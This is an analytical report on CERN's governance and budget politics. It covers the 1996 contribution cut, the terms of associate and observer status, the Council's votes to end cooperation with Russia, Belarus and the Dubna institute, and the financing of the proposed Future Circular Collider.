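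Equal treatment was expensive for the laboratory. CERN's budget was CHF 938 million a year, so cutting every member's contribution by 8.5% took away about 80 million. If Germany alone had paid 8.5% less, CERN would have lost only about 18 million a year. The other governments had a good reason to refuse Germany an exception, since any large contributor could have asked for the next one. They also saved money, which must have made equal treatment easier to defend.

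Germany was much more successful than Britain, which had demanded a 25% cut in the 1980s. Germany asked for a cut of less than a tenth, and granting it was cheaper for CERN than losing more than a fifth of its income in the middle of construction if Germany left.

The non-members limited how far the Council could cut or delay the project. Times Higher Education's *Collider slides off course* (1996) reported that a delay beyond 2005 would endanger the American contribution, and that the Americans already thought 2005 a year too late. Some member states feared that any cut would frighten off the outside partners. The United States was also unhappy because, Maiani says, CERN had explicitly agreed that American money would improve the project, not reduce the members' bills. The Council could not undo the cut for the Americans, but it kept the LHC's own funding at the level planned in 1994 and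 made the savings elsewhere. A government without a vote could thus influence the outcome if the project needed its money.

The episode also shows how little the 1994 consensus had settled. Every member had accepted the terms, and one had written to call them fair, but within two years two of the largest wanted to pay less. The Council adopts CERN's budget each year, so approving a machine is only a promise to keep voting for the money. In December 1996 the members agreed to make "every effort" to keep contributions from falling further before 2008. This was still only a statement of intent, though Germany and Britain welcomed the stability it would bring.

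### How CERN absorbed the cut

CERN spread its payments for the LHC until 2008, three years beyond the planned start, and could borrow from banks when it ran short. In 1997 it also cut take-home pay by 2.5% of basic salary, in return for five and a half extra days of leave. Because salaries made up about half of CERN's spending, the cut saved only about 1% of the budget. At the end of 1996 CERN closed two successful programmes, including the one that had just produced antihydrogen. Maiani recalls energetic protests from staff, who accused the management of giving in to the Council at the expense of CERN's scientific future.

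The plan had no reserve for unexpected costs. Llewellyn Smith told Riordan (2010), in *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, that Adams had a generous reserve when he built the 300 GeV accelerator, but that governments did not allow one for CERN's later machines. Germany acknowledged in a December 1996 declaration that the LHC would inevitably involve "a greater degree of risk". Maiani, who became Director-General in 1999, writes that everyone immediately forgot about the cut and left it for somebody to deal with later.

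In 2001 CERN raised its estimate of the LHC's cost by 18%. The Council accepted a delay from 2005 to 2007 and further cuts to other research, and CERN borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, as Physics World reported.

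## Associate members and observers

States can take part in CERN without a vote as associate members or as observers. Associates contribute every year to CERN's whole budget, usually paying far less than a full member with the same income would. Observer states contribute to a particular machine. In 2026 the associates together pay about CHF 44 million, or 3.6% of what the members pay. India alone pays CHF 18.9 million, which is more than 11 of the 25 voting members each pay.

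### Why CERN opened to states outside Europe

For more than 50 years the Council read the Convention as limiting membership to European states (Voss 2012, *Opening CERN to non-European States*). Physicists from elsewhere could still use CERN's machines. *A European laboratory for a global project* (Voss 2014) traces this policy to a time when Europe, North America and Japan all had large accelerators and let each other's physicists use them. The exchange became one-sided after the United States cancelled its largest collider and closed other major machines. By 2014 scientists from non-member states made up 39% of those taking part in CERN's work, but their governments had supplied only about 10% of the LHC accelerator, mostly in kind. Voss, then CERN's head of international relations, thought this way of funding was unlikely to work for the next large machine.

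The Council had already created an associate status for non-European states in December 2002. No state seems to have taken it up, since CERN counts Türkiye, which joined in 2015, as its first associate member.

In June 2010 the Council unanimously adopted a broader policy, set out in document CERN/2918/Rev. CERN Courier's *CERN Council opens the door to greater integration* (2010) reported that the policy made every state eligible for membership regardless of location. The policy also introduced the present associate status, which can be permanent or serve as the compulsory stage before full membership. An applicant needs an established particle physics community, firms with a reasonable chance of winning CERN contracts, and a government willing to support basic research.

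### What associates pay

An associate must pay at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member, and at least CHF 1 million a year. A state on the way to membership starts by paying at least 25%, and its payments then rise at a rate the Council agrees, according to *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017), a presentation by the CERN official responsible for relations with associates and non-members.

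The Council reviewed the policy in 2018 and 2019. CERN and the applicant still negotiate the payment above these minimums, but they must now consider how many scientists from the country use CERN and whether European particle physicists use facilities in that country. Presumably, a country pays more if many of its scientists use CERN and less if it has facilities that European physicists use. The review also linked the CHF 1 million minimum to CERN's costs, so the minimum rises each year. Croatia and Lithuania, which the Council admitted before the review ended, still pay exactly CHF 1 million.

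The table uses the payments in CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. It leaves out Chile, which became an associate only in April 2026.

| Associate | CHF million in 2026 | Full members that pay less |
|---|---|---|
| India | 18.9 | 11 |
| Brazil | 11.0 | 6 |
| Türkiye | 5.4 | 4 |
| Pakistan | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ireland | 1.8 | 0 |
| Cyprus | 1.2 | 0 |
| Latvia | 1.1 | 0 |
| Ukraine | 1.0 | 0 |
| Croatia | 1.0 | 0 |
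| Lithuania | 1.0 | 0 |

India and Brazil pay two-thirds of the total. All ten together pay slightly less than Switzerland, which has one vote.

The minimum contribution of CHF 1 million makes associate status a much better deal for large countries than for small ones. A state gets the full 90% discount only if its contribution as a member would be at least CHF 10 million, a little more than Hungary pays. Estonia pays CHF 2.1 million as a member, but as an associate it would still pay about half of that and would lose its vote.

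### What associates get

An associate member's scientists can take part in CERN's research and training, its firms can bid for contracts, and its citizens can apply for fixed-term jobs. Permanent jobs are open only to citizens of full members and, in exceptional cases, of states in the process of joining.

In principle, the contracts and jobs that CERN gives an associate member in a year may not be worth more than the country's contribution for that year. This limit is in the agreement that Cyprus signed in August 2025, which follows CERN's standard terms and which the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus printed in full in *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας μεταξύ της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας και του Ευρωπαϊκού Οργανισμού* (2026). If the total reaches the limit, CERN can stop inviting bids from the country's firms and stop considering its citizens for jobs until the total falls. A full member whose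 firms do well loses only some bidding advantages. The agreement does not guarantee that an associate will receive contracts and jobs up to the limit.

An associate member can speak in the Council's open and restricted sessions and in the Finance Committee. When the committee formally votes on a matter, it records any opinion the associate gives and sends it to the Council with the recommendation. The Scientific Policy Committee admits one observer from each associate to most of its meetings.

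Associates may not attend the Council's closed sessions. In June 2025, they could listen and comment in the restricted session where the Council approved the scale of contributions and the draft budget for 2026. According to CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Second Session of the Council* (2025), the Council used the closed session to appoint CERN's next directors, discuss how to fund and govern a possible new collider, and approve measures it could take against associates that fall behind on their payments.

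The next table compares the four kinds of participation.

| | Full member | Associate on the way to membership | Ordinary associate | Observer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Full share | At least 25% of a full share, rising | At least 10% of a full share | A substantial contribution to one project |
| Vote in the Council | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council sessions | All | Open and restricted | Open and restricted | Open, plus restricted items about its project |
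| Ceiling on contracts and jobs | No | Yes | Yes | Status gives no right to either |
| Admission | Unanimous secret ballot | Consensus | Consensus | Two-thirds of all members |

An associate's position is also less secure than a member's. The Council normally sends a task force every five years to check that the state still meets the criteria, and it can end the status if the state does not. It may suspend an associate's rights once the associate owes a full year's contribution, whereas a member keeps its vote until it owes about two years' worth. An associate that wants to leave must give the same notice as a member, unless both sides agree on an earlier date.

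### How states are admitted

Ireland applied for associate status in November 2023, and the Council appointed a task force the next month. A year later the task force reported that Ireland met the criteria. The Council then authorised the Director-General to send Ireland the standard terms and agree on its payment. Ireland accepted in March 2025, and the Council admitted it later that month, according to the CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025). Because the terms are standard, the payment is probably the only important term an applicant can negotiate. The state must then ratify the agreement and join the protocol that gives CERN its legal immunities.

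The Council admits associates by consensus, so one member that openly objects can keep an applicant out. A state that wants full membership needs consensus twice, first when the Council expresses interest in its request and again when it becomes an associate on the way to membership. It normally remains an associate for two to five years. The Council then votes by secret ballot, and the state is admitted only if every member state votes in favour.

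A member could use the secret ballot to defeat an applicant without admitting it, but only after the applicant had passed two open decisions and paid rising contributions for years. Most opposition is therefore likely to emerge earlier, when a government has to object openly. Each new member can also block later applicants, which associates cannot do.

A state can fail to complete the process without anyone voting against it, as Cyprus did. It applied for membership in 2009 and entered the preliminary stage in 2016. A task force visited in 2022 and found that Cyprus met its obligations but that its physics community was still too small and needed more funding. *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (CERN Council, 2025) records that the Council made it possible in 2023 to move from the preliminary stage to ordinary associate status, and that Cyprus asked to do so in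 March 2024. *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου ως Συνδεδεμένου Μέλους* (Νεοφύτου, 2026) reports that the Cypriot parliament unanimously approved the change in July 2026.

### India

India helped build the LHC and its detectors from 1996, and the Council made it an observer in 2002 in recognition of this work. Voss called observer status "honorary" because it let India attend open sessions but brought few other benefits or duties. India's Atomic Energy Commission approved associate membership in April 2012, but India did not apply until 2015. It became an associate member in January 2017.

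In 2012 CERN expected India to pay CHF 8.8 million in 2013, and by 2026 India's payment was more than twice that. CERN's budget has grown much more slowly, so most of the increase probably reflects India's economic growth. India now pays more than Romania, the Czech Republic or Finland, each of which has a vote. It also pays about 19 times as much as Croatia but has the same rights in meetings. When an associate pays more, only the limit on its contracts and jobs rises.

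If India now pays the minimum rate of 10%, full membership would cost it about CHF 189 million a year, roughly as much as Britain pays. It would then have one vote in the Council and a large weight in the Finance Committee, where India and Germany together could block a recommendation of the budget. Germany and France could no longer block it on their own, because India's entry would reduce the present members' shares.

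### Pakistan

Pakistan applied in 2013, and the Council adopted the resolution admitting it in September 2014. India was still an observer and had no say in the decision. When the Council admitted India two years later, Pakistan, by then an associate member, had no say either. If either rival had been a full member, it could have kept the other out by objecting.

Israel did have that power over Pakistan, with which it had no diplomatic relations. Israel had become a full member in January 2014, eight months before the Council admitted Pakistan. In December 2019 the Council unanimously appointed Eliezer Rabinovici, a member of the Israeli delegation, to the four-person task force for Pakistan's five-year review, according to CERN Council's *Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Session of the Council* (2019).

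Pakistan's admission would have been a harder test if the country had applied for full membership. As an associate, it pays CHF 2.0 million and cannot block decisions, so a government that disliked its presence had little to lose by not objecting. Because associates have no vote, they pay less and are easier to admit.

### Israel

Israel is the only full member outside Europe. It was an observer before it applied for membership, and it signed its agreement for the preliminary stage in October 2011. It became a member a little over two years later, close to the shortest time the policy allows. All 20 member states at the time had to agree.

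Israel pays CHF 28.8 million in 2026, the twelfth-largest contribution. As an ordinary associate it could pay as little as CHF 2.9 million. For the difference of about CHF 26 million a year, it gets a vote, access to permanent jobs, and contracts without the ceiling that applies to associates. Its representatives can also lead the Council, which elected Israel's Rabinovici as its President from January 2022, according to CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Fourth Session of the Council* (2021).

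Türkiye first applied for full membership, then changed its application to associate status, which it obtained in May 2015. Its payment of CHF 5.4 million implies that full membership could cost it up to CHF 54 million a year, so cost may well have been a reason for the change.

### Observers who pay for one project

The 2010 policy was meant to phase out observer status for states, presumably so that the countries with the most physicists at CERN would become associates or members. The United States and Japan became neither. The American economy is roughly six times the size of Germany's, so even 10% of what the United States would pay as a full member would be about CHF 150 million a year, nearly as much as France pays.

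The review of 2018–2019 therefore kept observer status but made it conditional on a "substantial contribution" to a major project. The Council sets the amount for each project, and chose CHF 25 million for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that will produce many more collisions (Tsesmelis, 2019, *News from CERN International Relations*). An observer can attend the Council's open sessions and the restricted discussions of its own project, and may speak there. The status ends when the project does, unless the state has by then made a substantial contribution to another.

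By September 2020 the United States had pledged at least CHF 25 million, and the Council granted it observer status for the upgrade in addition to its existing observer status for the LHC (Tsesmelis 2020, *Updates from CERN International Relations*). Japan followed in September 2024. Russia, the third observer that CERN had invited, lost its status after the invasion of Ukraine.

India pays CHF 25 million in about 16 months, and its payments continue every year. An observer can instead choose one machine, pay largely in equipment made at home, and stop when the project ends. The review also told CERN's management to seek a "fair share" of the laboratory's running and maintenance costs from states that had many users but for which neither form of membership was suitable. Observer status does not require these payments, so CERN has to negotiate them in separate agreements.

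### A fair price or payment without representation

CERN says associate members pay a reduced contribution for benefits that are "reduced accordingly". Bruce Mellado, a South African physicist who would like his country to join, similarly said in Research Professional News' *Countries vie to become first African associate members* that association would bring "additional expenses but also additional returns". On this reading, comparing India's and Estonia's contributions in francs is misleading, because Estonia pays its full income-based share while India may pay only a tenth of its own. If countries could get a full vote for a tenth of their share, few members would have reason to pay the rest.

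Associate membership is arguably payment without representation, because associates contribute to the general budget and their agreements bind them to decisions on which they cannot vote. Their contributions do not count towards the Finance Committee's financial majority either, although counting them would be simple and would give India a weight of only about 1.5%. By contrast, Poland and Greece, which were full members, kept their full votes in the 1990s while they paid reduced rates.

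Those reductions were meant to be temporary, but an associate can keep its discount indefinitely. India can ask for full membership if it wants a vote, though all 25 members would have to agree and it might have to pay ten times as much. For a country of India's size, the present terms seem reasonable for partial access. They are harder to defend for a country with an income like Estonia's, which would pay about half the full price for limited jobs, capped contracts and no vote.

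## The end of cooperation with Russia and Belarus, 2022–2024

Russia was an observer at CERN when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had no vote and paid nothing into the general budget, but about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at the laboratory. The Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. The cooperation did not end until 30 November 2024, and an international institute near Moscow still takes part in CERN's work.

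CERN had 23 member states at the time, so a decision requiring two-thirds of all members needed 16 votes. CERN does not publish vote counts, and the results in the table come from press reports.

| Date | Proposal | Majority needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Suspend Russia's observer status and start no new collaborations | Two-thirds of all members | Adopted |
| 25 March 2022 | Further restrictions on Russia, Belarus and the institute in Dubna | Presumably two-thirds of all members, at least for Dubna's observer status | Adopted |
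| June 2022 | Declare an intention to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus | Two-thirds of all members | Adopted |
| June 2022 | Review the agreement with Dubna | Simple majority | Adopted |
| 15 December 2023 | End the agreements with Russia and Belarus | Two-thirds of all members | Adopted: 17 in favour, 6 abstentions |
| March 2024 | End the agreement with Dubna | Two-thirds of all members | Failed; Germany abstained |
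| June 2024 | End the agreement with Dubna | Two-thirds of all members | Failed: 13 in favour |

### The first measures

The resolution of 8 March (CERN, 2022) based the sanctions on the laboratory's peaceful purpose. It cited the Convention's ban on military work and the founders' wish to bring nations together, and stated that one country's aggression against another violates those values. Opponents of the sanctions later cited the same founding purpose. The resolution also noted that all 23 member states had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion, so their governments had already taken a position when the delegates met in Geneva.

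On 24 March, Ukrainian scientists at CERN asked the Council to go further, in an *Address to the CERN Council* (2022) by Boychenko, Dalchenko and colleagues. The next day, the Council stopped granting visiting contracts to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes. It also suspended joint events with those institutes and the two sides' membership of each other's scientific committees. Scientists who already had contracts could carry on.

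CERN's existing agreement with Russia dated from 2019 and ran for five years, after which it would renew automatically for another five unless either side gave six months' notice. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement when it expired, but would keep following events in Ukraine (CERN, *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). Fabiola Gianotti, then Director-General, said this left "the door ajar" (Research Professional News, *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*).

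The declaration let governments take a public position less than four months into the war while Russian specialists kept working on the experiments. But the agreements would still have renewed automatically if the Council had done nothing more.

### The vote of December 2023

The member states met informally in August 2023 to discuss the agreements, and in October the Council postponed the decision to its last session of the year. That session was its last chance to give Belarus six months' notice, since the Belarusian agreement expired on 27 June 2024. The Council could have waited until May 2024 to give Russia the same notice.

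CERN's management gave the governments reasons for caution. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which relies mostly on anonymous sources, management told them confidentially that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" for the LHC. It had also identified about 100 potential "security problems", a phrase the sources would not explain. Scientists who had criticised the war might face reprisals if they went home, and others might end up working for the Russian military.

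Many physicists opposed ending cooperation. A group called Science4Peace argued that sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and harmed colleagues who had condemned the war at some risk to themselves. It also warned that other countries might hesitate to invest in CERN's projects if they could later be excluded for political reasons. There is little sign of this so far in CERN's membership. Ireland and Chile have become associate members since the vote, though neither is a likely target of European sanctions.

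Supporters of a break pointed out that Russian institutes had publicly endorsed the invasion. One Council member called the idea of keeping science apart from politics "a red herring" and asked a reporter whether they had seen the film *Oppenheimer*.

On 15 December the Council voted by secret ballot. The Geneva Observer reported that 17 states voted to end the agreements, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Abstentions counted against the proposal, so both agreements would have stayed in force if two of the 17 had abstained instead. As in every Council vote, states' votes were not weighted by their contributions.

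The discussion that morning was short. Governments had already decided how to vote, and John Ellis, a physicist who had worked at CERN for 38 years, believed the British position came from the very top of the government. So foreign policy seems to have settled any differences between a country's scientific and administrative delegates. Ellis thought most scientists would have been uncomfortable with the result.

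Russia could not take part in the decision. Ukraine, an associate member since 2016, also had no vote and no seat in the closed sessions on the matter. Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's foreign ministry, called the outcome "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But either side could end the agreement with notice, and Russia had no way to contest the vote within CERN.

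### If Russia had been a member

Russia came fairly close to a more secure position at CERN. In 2012 it applied for associate membership, which would have cost about €10 million a year, but it withdrew the application in 2018, according to T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024). Russian officials also considered full membership, and a figure of $115 million was mentioned in 2019.

Russia would still have had no vote as an associate member, and as a full member it would have had only one, too few to block a two-thirds majority alone. But a full member would have been much harder to remove. The Council can expel a member that fails its treaty obligations, but the ban on military work does not bind the members themselves, so it is doubtful that invading another country would count as such a failure. Russia would also have paid $115 million a year, nearly a tenth of CERN's budget, and the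 other members would have had to replace that money.

The 2023 decision is therefore weak evidence of how CERN would treat a member that threatened the security of the others, but better evidence of how it treats partners without a vote. Soviet and Russian physicists had worked with CERN since the 1950s and had helped build the LHC, but this did not stop CERN from ending the cooperation once 17 member states wanted it to end.

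### The institute in Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is in Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies set it up in 1956 as a counterpart to CERN, and the two have worked together since 1957. In 2024 it had 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists from Russia who worked at CERN belonged to JINR.

In March 2022 the Council suspended JINR's observer status and ruled out new joint projects, much as it did with Russia. In June the Council said it intended to end its agreement with Russia, but it promised only to review the one with JINR, which ran until January 2025 (CERN, 2022).

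The main argument for the distinction was legal. JINR is an intergovernmental organisation like CERN, and ending the agreement would also have affected countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus that had not invaded Ukraine. One scientist told The Geneva Observer that JINR is no more Russia than CERN is Switzerland. Others wanted to keep a channel open to Russian physicists until the war ended. László Lengyel, a Hungarian member of the Council, told Swiss television that the question was simply whether to continue a research collaboration that worked well.

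The comparison with Switzerland is weak on money and staff. Switzerland pays less than 4% of CERN's budget, whereas Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of the LHC experiments, counted at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes among JINR's partners. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative at CERN, said some research in Dubna had military uses and called JINR a back door for Russian spies. CERN replied that it does only peaceful research and that its relations with JINR were by then largely symbolic.

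Grynyov's warning about spies appeared in The Times on 5 June 2024, two weeks before the Council was due to vote. On 13 June Vladimir Putin visited Dubna, praised Russia's openness to scientific cooperation and said joint work by science and industry was crucial to the country's security. Ukrainian scientists circulated the remarks at CERN as proof that JINR served the Russian state.

The proposal to end the agreement still failed. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a republished T-invariant article, reported that 13 of the 23 states voted for it. At least four of the states that had voted in December to break with Russia therefore did not vote to break with JINR. T-invariant's sources also described a failed vote in March, in which they said Germany's abstention was decisive. CERN's record of the March session contains no decision on JINR, and Germany's abstention could have been decisive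 only if 15 other states were in favour, two more than in June.

Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* confirms that the June proposal fell short of two-thirds and reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the break. If Hungary cast the only vote against, the count was 13 to 1 with nine abstentions. Thirteen votes would have been enough to adopt CERN's yearly budget, which needs two-thirds of the states voting, but they were three short of two-thirds of all members.

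The renewal clause mattered just as much. The agreement continued unless the Council ended it, so JINR's supporters needed only eight states to withhold their votes. If renewal had required the same two-thirds majority, they would have needed 16 votes and could have had at most ten.

The restrictions of March 2022 still apply, so JINR's scientists can work at CERN only if they were involved before then. The Russian side narrowed the exception further. Some Russian physicists had hoped to keep their access by joining JINR, but Mikhail Kovalchuk, an ally of Putin who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute, forbade the staff of his institute and its affiliates to do so. He called the return of Russian specialists from CERN a "gift".

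JINR says that 180 of its employees work for CERN and that the agreement runs for another five years, which would take it to January 2030. In 2026, CERN's position was still that JINR's participation continues under the restrictions of 2022, according to *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a CERN page for visiting scientists. CERN now has 25 members, so ending the agreement would take 17 votes.

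### Scientists and their names on papers

The number of Russian and Belarusian scientists working with CERN fell well before the agreements expired, from about 1,000 at the start of the war to 850 in August 2023 and about 500 that December. The long notice period helped many of them stay in the field. About 90 found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could continue at CERN. Management gave priority to people who were essential to the machines and to those for whom going home was dangerous. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

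The experiments had their own dispute over publications. Papers from the LHC list every member of a collaboration and their institute, and some scientists did not want to appear alongside institutes that had endorsed the war. In spring 2023 the four main LHC collaborations agreed on a common approach to authors from Russia, Belarus and JINR. The papers still listed these authors but, Physics Today reported, left out the names of Russian institutes.

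This met the objection to the institutes without denying individuals credit for their work, but it left open what would happen after November 2024. Ellis worried that Russian colleagues would lose the right to sign results they had helped to produce, which Ellis considered a matter of elementary scientific morality. CERN treated them like anyone else who leaves a collaboration, so their names stay on the collaboration's papers for one more year.

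### Who covered the missing money

Russian institutes had paid 4.5% of the cost of running the LHC experiments, about CHF 2.3 million a year. They had also promised equipment for the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, valued this equipment at CHF 50 million, while an agency report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put it at CHF 40 million. Even the higher figure, which covers several years, is about 4% of what the member states pay CERN in a single year.

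CERN itself took over the accelerator parts that Russia was to supply. The two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, were short about CHF 20 million expected from JINR and from institutes in Russia and Belarus, according to Mnich's presentation *CERN Status and News*. The other countries in those collaborations had to make up the difference, but they could not simply divide it in proportion to their size, because some components needed expertise or workshops that only certain institutes had.

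CERN's members gave up a small amount of money and a larger amount of skilled labour, and they had nearly three years to replace both. Their decision is weak evidence of what losses they would accept if a sanctioned country paid as much as Germany or supplied a part that no one else could make.

### Ukraine's contribution

On the Finance Committee's recommendation, the Council also waived Ukraine's entire contribution for 2023 (CERN, *Two-Hundred-and-Eleventh Session of the Council*, 2023), and it did the same for 2024. The member states covered the shortfall in proportion to their shares of the budget. The Council also passed resolutions on Ukraine's contributions for 2022 and 2025, probably with similar terms.

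The sums were small. CERN lists a Ukrainian contribution of CHF 1.0 million for 2026, and Germany's share of covering it would be about CHF 200,000 and Estonia's less than CHF 2,000. The Council decided on each year separately and, unlike with Greece and Spain in earlier decades, did not make Ukraine promise to resume full payment by a fixed date.

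## The decision on the Future Circular Collider

CERN wants to build a collider 91 kilometres around under the Swiss-French border, at a cost of about CHF 15 billion. In May 2026 the Council unanimously named it the preferred next machine, but did not agree to build or pay for it. The Council aims to decide in 2028. Before then, CERN has to find several billion francs outside its regular budget and win over Germany, which told the Council in 2024 that the collider was not affordable.

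### The machine and its cost

The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would begin as the FCC-ee, a machine that collides electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. These collisions are much cleaner than the LHC's proton collisions, so physicists could measure the Higgs boson far more precisely. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives an expected yield of 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years. CERN could later install a more powerful proton collider in the same tunnel.

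Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the collider's cost at CHF 15.3 billion. Digging the tunnel, 200 metres underground, accounts for slightly more than a third of this, so a simpler machine would not be much cheaper. The official fallback has two collision points instead of four, less accelerating power and no top-quark studies. It would save about 15%, or CHF 2.3 billion, and CERN could add the missing parts later.

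According to a CERN brochure (2026), the spending would be spread over about 12 years and most of it would come from the annual budget. The total spending would average almost CHF 1.28 billion a year, slightly more than the member states' combined contributions in 2026. Paying for the collider entirely out of ordinary income would leave CERN with very little for anything else in those years.

Estimates differ on how much must come from elsewhere. *Impressions from the FCC Week* (Guimarães da Costa, 2026), a report to colleagues in Beijing on talks by CERN's leaders, puts this at CHF 4–5 billion. (The slide has "MCHF", or millions, evidently by mistake.) The other 10–11 billion would take at least 70% of the members' contributions for 12 years, and CERN also has to run the LHC until 2041, so it would presumably have to borrow and repay the loans later, as it did for the LHC. Nature's *What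 a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans* reports that only about half of the construction cost fits within the existing budget, leaving more than CHF 7 billion to find.

A flat budget would also put pressure on the rest of the laboratory. Canelli (2026) notes in *Europe's Future Circular Collider could revolutionize particle physics* that CERN reduced its permanent staff by about 800 while it built the LHC, which cost much less than the Future Circular Collider would.

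### The state of the decision

The Council made its choice on 22 May 2026 in Budapest, when it updated the European Strategy for Particle Physics, a long-term plan that physicists draft and the Council approves. According to Guimarães da Costa, the physics communities of 24 of the 25 member states backed the FCC-ee, and 20 also backed the later proton collider.

CERN Council's *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) calls the strategy a "scientific vision" and states that it is not a funding decision by the member states. Building the collider will require separate decisions under the Convention and CERN's financial rules. The table lists the main steps, taken mostly from Guimarães da Costa's account.

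| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May–October 2026 | Public consultations in France and Switzerland |
| February 2027 | Informal Council retreat in Tallinn on how to govern and finance the collider |
| Early 2028 | New cost estimate, register of risks and plan for contributions in kind |
| From June 2028 | Council decision |
| 2029–2032 | Detailed technical design |
| 2032 or 2033 | Start of construction |
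| About 2045–2048 | First collisions |

The date of the vote is less firm than the table suggests. The resolution calls for management to make "every effort" to enable the Council to decide by 2028, but the project's master schedule puts the decision in the second quarter of 2029. According to CERN, the Council approved in June 2026 the design work that is meant to produce the new cost estimate. The funding was still not in place in late October, when WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) described difficult negotiations ahead.

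### What the main payers have said

Germany objected in the Council in February 2024, and its research ministry, BMBF (2024), repeated the objection publicly that May at a meeting of German particle physicists. The ministry called the financing plan "extremely vague" because it relied on outside partners who had promised nothing. It said Germany could not provide the planned funding, so the collider "has to be considered as not affordable". The ministry wanted CERN to prepare for several scenarios, including one without the FCC-ee. It was not threatening to leave CERN, whose future it called its highest priority.

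Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation* put Germany's expected contribution at €4–5 billion out of €16 billion. Germany's usual share of about 21% would be only €3.4 billion. The higher figure may include extra payments, or a larger German share if other money did not arrive.

Germany's particle physics community takes a different view from its government. In a statement for the strategy update, it gave the FCC-ee its highest priority but also asked CERN for a "solid and affordable financial plan".

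Germany could vote for the strategy in 2026 without withdrawing its objection, because the resolution committed no money. It has received only part of what it asked for in 2024. The Council's President, Fountas (2026), writes in *Regrouping for success* that some member states asked for information they need to get their finance agencies to approve the project. Management will give them a comparison of options on paper, but the Council did not support developing alternative machines in parallel. The comparison, according to Guimarães da Costa, will be between the full FCC-ee and the reduced version, both of which need the 91-kilometre tunnel.

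Britain, France and Italy also voted for the strategy, which shows that they accept the scientific choice but doesn't show how much they would pay. In June 2024, Research Professional News found three member states besides Germany that were still undecided about the collider. Karl Jakobs, who led the drafting of the strategy, told Physics Today that members may be unable to pay more than they do now, especially as many are raising their defence spending because of the war in Ukraine.

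France and Switzerland also have to allow the construction. France opened a public debate on 2 June 2026, and CERN (2026) lists the results of both countries' consultations among the things the Council will consider. A 2024 Swiss law lets the national government approve strategically important CERN buildings on Swiss territory. In August 2026, Switzerland's state secretary for research, Martina Hirayama, assured CERN that the country was preparing early for its role as host, according to E2's *CERN's new Director-General visits Bern* (2026). Those preparations include support for accelerator research, but that support is not a promise to help pay for the tunnel.

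### Money from outside the scale

The next table shows where the missing billions might come from. The host-state figure is only an illustration, based on the roughly 7% of the LHC's cost that France and Switzerland covered with voluntary payments.

| Source | Possible amount | Share of the cost | Current standing in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private donors | €860 million, pledged | About 5% | None |
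| European Union | €3 billion, in a draft budget | About 18% | Observer |
| France and Switzerland | CHF 1.1 billion, at the LHC's proportion | 7% | One vote each |
| United States and Japan | Open | Open | Observers for the upgraded LHC |
| China | Open | Open | None |

The private pledges and the EU money would together bring in about CHF 3.6 billion. If the gap is CHF 4–5 billion, host payments on the scale of the LHC's could cover most or all of the rest. If the gap is half the cost, CERN would still need about CHF 3 billion more.

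The private donors who pledged 860 million euros for the collider include the entrepreneurs Xavier Niel and John Elkann, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, according to AlphaGalileo's *Private donors pledge 860 million euros for CERN’s Future Circular Collider*. Physics Today calls these the first private donations to a major CERN project. The foundation that CERN set up in 2014 to raise private money had collected little more than CHF 17 million by the end of 2025.

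The donors get no vote, but their money may already have had some effect. In November 2025 the Council gave the pledges obtained so far as one reason to continue working on the project, according to CERN's announcement. The donors also promised the money specifically for this collider, so choosing another could mean losing it. That is a small advantage in a project of this size, and the physicists had strong scientific reasons for their choice. More awkwardly, some donors may remain anonymous to the public, since CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025) mentions a plan to announce the identity of "most of" them.

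**The European Union.** The European Commission proposed the €3 billion in July 2025, in its draft EU budget for 2028–2034. Over those seven years, it would average about CHF 400 million a year, far more than Germany pays CERN. It would also create a new kind of relationship, since the Commission had been spending about €10 million a year on joint projects with CERN. In a brochure from April 2025, CERN described EU money as crucial to keeping the collider "predominantly European", and promised to develop the project closely with the Commission if it became a significant partner. This could mean giving the Commission a seat on a project board. Giving it a vote in the Council would presumably require an amendment to the Convention, which every member state would have to accept.

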